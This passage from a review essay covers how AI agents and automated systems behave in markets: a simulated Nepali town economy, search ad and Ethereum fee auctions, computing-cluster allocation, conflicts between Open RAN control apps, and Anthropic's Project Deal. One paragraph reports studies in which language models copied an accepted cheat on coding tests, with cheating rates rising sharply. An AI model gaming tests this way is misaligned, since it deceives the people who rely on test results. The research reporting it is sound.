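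Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that an agent that always picks the first option will choose each of two products half the time if the experimenter swaps their positions, and so appear indifferent. Averaging over both orders can therefore hide the agent's habit of picking whichever product comes first.

### A town where prices hardly moved

Hayek's argument for markets depends on people changing prices when conditions change. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do this. Its simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, had 100 agents and 762 businesses. Agents could work, shop and talk, and those that owned businesses could also set prices and wages. The study compared two-week runs with few tourists to two-week runs with many.

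| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | about 1.2 |

Neither the change in wages nor the change in repricing was statistically significant. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and almost all the extra money stayed with the businesses. Giving money directly to households also did little to make it circulate. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of the money about 13 days later.

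The agents could change prices but did so only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Language-model sellers in the pricing experiments raised prices readily, but setting prices was their whole task, whereas here it was one of 19 possible actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the starting menus made prices sticky by design, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result. The experiment shows that giving agents the power to set prices isn't enough to make prices carry information, but it doesn't show that language-model agents can't run a price system.

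Agents also failed to learn from repeated errors. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of simultaneous conversations. The error message included this reason, but the agents kept sending invitations at about the same rate. A no-regret learner would have stopped if another action yielded a higher reward.

The length of the run affected the conclusions too. Over two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between start and finish. In the only run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75.

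### From one model to another

When Regmi and colleagues replaced the town's main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed. Median wealth fell by 23%, and the failure rate for economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though that comparison used only six pairs of runs.

Models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies. Full disclosure lowered total gains for GPT-6 Sol and raised them for GPT-6 Luna. In Kireyev's hotel test, the largest GPT-5.4 model was willing to pay $107 for one extra point in review score, and the smallest $500.

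The cheating results vary even more. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Anthropic's models don't all behave this way. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied teammates' cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

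Some findings held across several models. An accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Full disclosure in auctions did harm in nine of ten models. It also did harm when Erdogan and colleagues paired four different models in all six combinations, with each pair losing between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points. These runs all used low reasoning effort, so agents that think for longer may behave differently.

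Results from a model playing against itself may not predict results when it plays against a different model. When copies of one model played every role in an auction, full disclosure improved results only for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it worsened results for all three pairs of models that included Gemini.

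## Observations of deployed systems

In a working system, unlike in an experiment, nobody can calculate the best possible outcome, because the agents' values are private and traffic, prices and software all change at once. But the agents' owners have something to lose. The five cases below vary in how much real operation they involve, and the evidence on mobile networks comes mostly from simulations and test installations.

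| System | What an agent controls | What it sees | How conflicts end | What couples the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search advertising | its bid for a click | its own place, and at first rivals' bids | auction | a few places per page |
| Ethereum | its transactions and the fees it offers | the current fee and most pending transactions | a posted fee, plus tips | limited space, and profits that go to whoever is first |
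| Computing clusters | its requests or bids | its own needs, and prices if there are any | auction or a sharing rule | the same machines |
| Mobile networks | some radio settings | some performance measures | latest command, priority or bargaining | shared settings and measures |
| Project Deal | offers and acceptances | its owner's wishes and a public channel | bargaining in pairs | one buyer per item |

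### Search advertising

In 2002, Overture, which Yahoo later bought, sold places beside search results in a first-price auction. The highest bidder for a keyword got the top place, and advertisers paid their own bids whenever a user clicked. Some advertisers used a program that reacted to rival bids by raising the advertiser's bid a cent at a time, up to a limit, and cutting it whenever a lower bid would keep the same place.

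*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) shows how bids can cycle when two advertisers keep responding to each other. Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to one and $0.60 to the other, and the minimum bid is $0.05. The bids climb until the first advertiser offers $0.61. The second can't profitably beat that, so it drops to $0.05, which still secures second place. The first then needs only $0.06 to stay on top, and the bids start climbing again. No pair of bids is a Nash equilibrium, so the bidding never settles. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined a year of bids on 1,000 leading keywords, from June 2002 to June 2003, and found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and in most periods.

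With two bidders, the advertiser that valued the top place most held it only about half the time. The cycles could also reduce Overture's revenue. With only one place to sell, the price in the example would average about $0.33, compared with $0.60 in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

Overture sold several places per keyword, so Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what VCG payments would have raised from the same advertisers. For keywords with at least ten bidders, revenue would have been 7% to 9% higher on average, but across all keywords, the average one would have earned 34% less. VCG charges advertisers only for the clicks they take from others, and they take few when a keyword has few bidders. In the estimates, the second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as the first. If only two advertisers want a keyword, the top one takes 22.3% of the other's possible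 clicks, while the lower one takes none and so pays nothing.

The estimates treat an advertiser's highest bid in a week as the full value of a click, which may be too low. They also assume that everyone would have bid honestly under VCG. The bids alone can't confirm either assumption.

At that point, search engines chose the *generalised second-price auction* rather than VCG, first Google and later Yahoo. Edelman and Ostrovsky analysed it in a separate paper with Michael Schwarz. In the auction's simplest form, ads still appear in order of bids, but each advertiser pays the bid of the one below it. Cutting a bid no longer saves money unless the advertiser also gives up its place.

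Unlike a second-price auction for one item, the generalised second-price auction isn't truthful. Suppose the top ad position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 78, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $2. If all three bid honestly, the highest bidder pays $8 a click and gains $200. If it bid $7 instead, it would get the second position at $2 a click and gain $624.

To check whether the new rule had stabilised bidding, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes in March and April 2005. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo. On Yahoo, two websites swapped the top place for "mesothelioma" all afternoon, while one company held the top place for "car rent" for the whole period. They no longer had data on the bids, so they couldn't rule out a technical cause for the changes.

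### Display advertising's return to first prices

Display advertising, which fills spaces on ordinary web pages, moved from second-price to first-price auctions after publishers began offering each space through several exchanges at once. If each exchange runs a second-price auction and forwards its price to a final comparison, the highest bidder can lose. Suppose one exchange has bids of 10 and 4 and forwards a price of 4, while another has bids of 6 and 5 and forwards 5. The space goes to the bidder at 6 instead of the bidder at 10. In first-price auctions, the exchanges forward the winning bids themselves.

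Second-price auctions also required bidders to trust the auctioneer, because the winner can't check the second-highest bid and a dishonest auctioneer can invent one. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma*, proved that the first-price auction is the only revenue-maximising sealed-bid auction in which the auctioneer can't profit from this kind of lie.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies publishers that switched to first-price auctions at different times, which allows a better comparison than Google's 2019 switch. Prices jumped by 35% to 75% immediately after a switch. After the later switches, the increase faded as bidders learned to bid less than their values. The data show how prices adjusted, but not whether the ad space went to the advertisers that valued it most, because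 those values were private.

### Ethereum's transaction fees

Ethereum is a public ledger on which people exchange money and run programs. About every 12 seconds, a block producer adds a block of pending transactions. Space in a block is limited, and Ethereum measures it in units of computing work called *gas*. Until August 2021, users competed for space in a first-price auction and had to guess what others would bid.

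The new rule sets a *base fee* per unit of gas, which every transaction in the block pays. After each block, the fee changes according to how full the block was:

next base fee = base fee × [1 + (gas used − target) / (8 × target)]

A full block, which holds twice the target, raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. If the base fee is 40 and a block uses 1.5 times the target, the next base fee is 42.5. Users state the most they will pay in total and how much of it the producer may keep as a tip. The protocol destroys the base fee, so the producer gets only the tip.

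*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) compares Ethereum's EIP-1559 fee rule with ordinary auctions by checking each for three kinds of manipulation.

| Rule | Users gain by bidding below their value | Producer gains by adding fake transactions | Producer and users gain by a private deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | yes | no | no |
| Second-price auction | no | yes | yes |
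| Base fee and tips | only when the base fee is too low | no | no |

Second-price auctions for block space fail because the block producer runs the auction and can add fake bids. Suppose a block has room for two transactions, three users bid 10, 8 and 3, and each winner pays the highest losing bid. The producer should collect 6, but it can collect 15.8 by adding a fake bid of 7.9.

The base fee avoids this because the producer can't change it within the block. Each user faces a fixed price and does best to accept it whenever the transaction is worth more to them, as with the menus in truthful mechanisms. The protocol also destroys the base fee, so the producer can't secretly refund part of it. If the producer kept a base fee of 5, it could accept a transaction worth only 4 to its sender and refund 2. Both would gain, and the posted fee would no longer be the real price.

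The exception in the table arises when demand jumps. If more users will pay the base fee than the block can hold, they compete through tips, which is a first-price auction again. Ten consecutive full blocks raise the fee to about 3.2 times its starting level, so a sudden rush can keep this auction going for a couple of minutes. Roughgarden's results for producers cover only one block at a time. A group of producers that controlled many blocks might gain by leaving some of them partly empty to lower the fee.

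*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022), named after the proposal that introduced the rule, found that users in the same block paid more similar prices and waited less time, but the overall level of fees changed little. A designer should expect roughly this result, since a better pricing rule doesn't create more block space. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2021) found that blocks in the first month matched the target on average but swung sharply between nearly full and nearly empty. Because the fee moves by at most an eighth per block, it also lagged behind sudden bursts of demand.

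The base fee sets a price for space in a block but not for a position within it. Many pending transactions are public, so a bot that sees a large purchase coming can buy just before it and sell just after it at the higher price. If two bots want the same opportunity, only the one placed earlier in the block profits. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) documented bidding wars between such bots before the reform, and the bots continued to compete afterwards through tips and private payments. After validators replaced miners as block producers in September 2022, most validators let specialist builders bid for the right to assemble their blocks.

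These bots undermine the table's assumption that the producer cares only about fees. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden later proved that if producers can also profit from the contents of a block, no useful fee rule gives both them and the users a reason to be honest. Public records aren't enough to determine how much this costs users, because some payments happen outside the ledger and a user's willingness to pay isn't recorded there.

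### Shared computing clusters

Payments within a company can be mere accounting entries, as in the experimental market at Google described in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009). Users bid for quotas, which were long-term rights to bundles of resources in particular clusters. A program simulated an auction in which prices started higher in busier clusters and rose until demand no longer exceeded supply.

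Some users moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Others paid large premiums to stay where they were, which Stokely and colleagues attribute to the engineering work a move would have required. A central planner would have had trouble learning these costs, much as Hayek argued. The results were preliminary and had no comparison group, so they can't show whether the moves saved more than they cost.

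Few markets for allocating computing resources have lasted. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) discusses the reasons. Users have to predict what their jobs will need and put a value on it, which is difficult and takes time. Someone also has to decide how much currency each user gets, and simpler rules are often good enough when machines aren't scarce.

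Users also manipulate simple allocation rules. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) reports that one large search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could keep them busy. Users then added infinite loops to their code. In a Yahoo cluster with separate slots for two stages of a job, one user found the first-stage slots crowded and rewrote jobs to do the first-stage work in second-stage slots.

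Their alternative, *dominant resource fairness*, uses no money. A user's dominant resource is the one for which it needs the largest share of the cluster's total. The rule gives every user an equal share of its own dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

Suppose A and B share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A's dominant resource is memory, since each of its tasks takes 2/9 of the memory but only 1/9 of the processors. B's is processors, since each of its tasks takes 1/3 of them but only 1/18 of the memory. The rule gives A three tasks and B two, so that each has 2/3 of its dominant resource. If each had received half of everything, A could have run only 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, counting fractions of a task.

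| What A claims one task needs | What A receives | Tasks A can actually run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (the truth) | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 6 GB | 2.25 processors, 13.5 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 2 GB | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |

With each lie, A gets more of one resource and less of the other, and can't use the surplus. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that no user gains by lying about their needs, that no user prefers another's allocation, and that every user does at least as well as with an equal split.

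The proof assumes that tasks need resources in fixed proportions and that a user can't pose as two users. The rule also has no measure of urgency, such as payments, so it treats an overnight test the same as a repair that customers are waiting for. Ghodsi and colleagues tested the rule on a small cluster and in simulations based on Facebook's workloads, and it later became an option in the widely used Hadoop software. Its adoption shows that operators found it practical, but doesn't show how often users still try to cheat.

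### Control applications in mobile networks

Mobile operators run programs that continually adjust their radio equipment. In older networks, a single supplier usually wrote all of them and could prevent clashes in advance. Open RAN, a radio network design with standard interfaces, lets operators combine programs from rival suppliers. Programs called *xApps* act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Each controls some settings and monitors some performance measures, and each can run without information about the others' objectives.

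*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) surveys 106 papers and explains the three kinds of conflict named in the Open RAN standards.

| Conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | two applications set the same parameter | one raises a handover setting to avoid dropped calls, and another lowers it to move users off a busy cell |
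| Indirect | they set different parameters that are known to affect the same measure | one tilts an antenna and another changes the handover setting, and both shift the boundary between cells |
| Implicit | one application harms another's measure through a link that nobody had recorded | one switches off part of a cell to save energy, and another sees its users' speeds fall without knowing why |

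When two applications are in direct conflict and no rule settles it, the latest command takes effect. The application that was overridden isn't notified, detects no improvement and sends its command again, so the conflict can continue indefinitely. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) cites tests in which an application for speed and another for saving energy halved the network's throughput once they began to oscillate.

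Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) point out in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* that an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one as soon as someone records the link behind it, so the distinction depends on what the operator knows. In *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026) studied applications that act only when a measure leaves its acceptable range. Two such applications can safely share a parameter if some value of it keeps both their measures in range.

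### Priority against bargaining

Operators can resolve a conflict by ranking the applications, as Adamczyk and Kliks proposed in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), or by looking for a compromise. Suppose a coverage application requests a transmitter power of 40 units and an energy-saving application requests 30. Each application gains 10 at the power it requested, and its gain falls linearly to 0 at the power the other requested. If the operator blocks both requests, neither gains anything. A priority rule sets the power at 40 or 30, depending on which application ranks higher. Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the gains, sets it at 35.

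The bargaining rule relies on each application's report of what each setting is worth to it, and those reports can be false. If the energy-saving application reports that any power above 34 is worthless to it, the rule selects 32, and the application's true gain rises from 5 to 8. This matters when rival suppliers write the applications. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, described in Wadud and Sinha's survey, one application's false reports lowered the whole network's performance by 10%. A fixed priority rule doesn't use such reports, so this false report would have no effect under it.

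Priority rules also have the better evidence from real equipment. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested such a rule on a radio installation in Virginia. Two applications competed to set how much capacity a group of users got, and throughput improved when the controller blocked the lower-ranked one. The test covered only direct conflicts, as did the earlier hardware tests that Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) list in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*.

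A 2026 study by Armstrong and colleagues, which the survey also describes, tested bargaining in a simulated network of 19 cells. Seven slower-acting applications judged each other's proposals without a central controller. Whether a proposal went ahead depended on a version of Nash's rule that gave more weight to applications whose past predictions had been accurate. This weighting limited the influence of failing applications and may also discourage false reports.

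*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) includes both kinds of rule in one simulation. For each conflict, a controller scored six possible responses, including priority and three compromise rules, and could also wait or do nothing. It chose one of the compromise rules in 61% of its interventions. This is weak evidence that compromise works better, because the scores came from a model that already rated that rule as highly effective and low in overhead. Wadud and colleagues did not measure speeds or energy use after each decision.

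The headline result depends on the measure. The controller gained 3.9 times as much per intervention as one that always intervened, but it intervened far less often, and its average gain per conflict was lower, at 0.027 compared with 0.034. The simple rule of intervening whenever the expected gain was positive scored 0.047.

A later simulation let the controller's decisions change the network. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), a coverage application asks for more power while an energy-saving one asks for less. If the weakest signal is comfortably above the operator's minimum, the controller allows both requests. If the signal is clearly too weak, it shrinks or blocks the power reduction. In doubtful cases, it postpones the reduction for a limited time. In a network of 13 base stations and 117 devices, the controller avoided 30% of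 unnecessary interventions. It was about as energy-efficient as a fixed priority rule and 2.6% more energy-efficient than having no rule.

None of these tests compares priority with bargaining on a live network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists a comparison of negotiated and one-sided decisions under realistic workloads as future work. Live tests are difficult because most applications are proprietary and operators can't risk disrupting customers' calls to provoke a rare conflict. There is least evidence on implicit conflicts, which neither rule can help resolve until someone identifies the applications involved.

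### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers and bargained in a public Slack channel, where a program gave them turns at random. The agents could not consult the employees they represented. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

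The market had no auction or other central rule for resolving conflicts. If two agents wanted the same item, they could raise their offers until the seller accepted one. Each agent knew its owner's wishes and whatever others had posted, much like agents in the laboratory markets, who know only their own values.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of these versions, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the rest used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Participants didn't know which model represented them.

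| Comparison of Opus with Haiku | Difference |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Price for the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price for the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Owner's rating of a deal's fairness, where 4 is even | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The price differences are large next to a median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer got the same broken bicycle for $65 from an Opus agent and $38 from a Haiku agent. Yet owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher initial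 asking prices.

A higher price for the bicycle moves $27 from the buyer to the seller and leaves their combined gain unchanged. The extra deals are better evidence that stronger agents also create value, but Anthropic didn't report what share of the possible gains the market achieved. Erdogan and colleagues could calculate that share in their experiments because they had assigned the values. Real owners can also be wrong about what they want, or leave it out of a ten-minute interview. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

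The random assignment makes the comparison between the models fairly convincing. The success of the market as a whole is harder to interpret, because there was no comparison with people trading the same goods themselves. The participants were volunteers who worked together and had little reason to cheat each other. Anthropic warns that companies might try to manipulate agents or extract their owners' secrets, and Project Deal didn't test either.

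### A proposal for designed agent markets

Project Deal was small and deliberately set up. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, discusses what might happen when agents trade on a much larger scale. It reports no deployed market or experiment of its own.

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged, and by their *permeability*, which is how easily events inside them affect the human economy. Project Deal was designed and permeable, since its agents spent real money on real goods. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. Their main worry is a failure that spreads, like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices.

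Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. In one example, two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in exchange for some of the other's currency, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its user. The designer would have to control how much of the currency circulates, as with credits inside a company. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents eventually have to obtain things that people want.

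Proposals for agent markets include auctions for allocating resources fairly and credentials that let agents establish whom they can trust. One concern is that people with more capable assistants may get better deals. Equal budgets would not be enough to prevent this, because everyone in Project Deal started with $100 and the people with the stronger model still got better prices.
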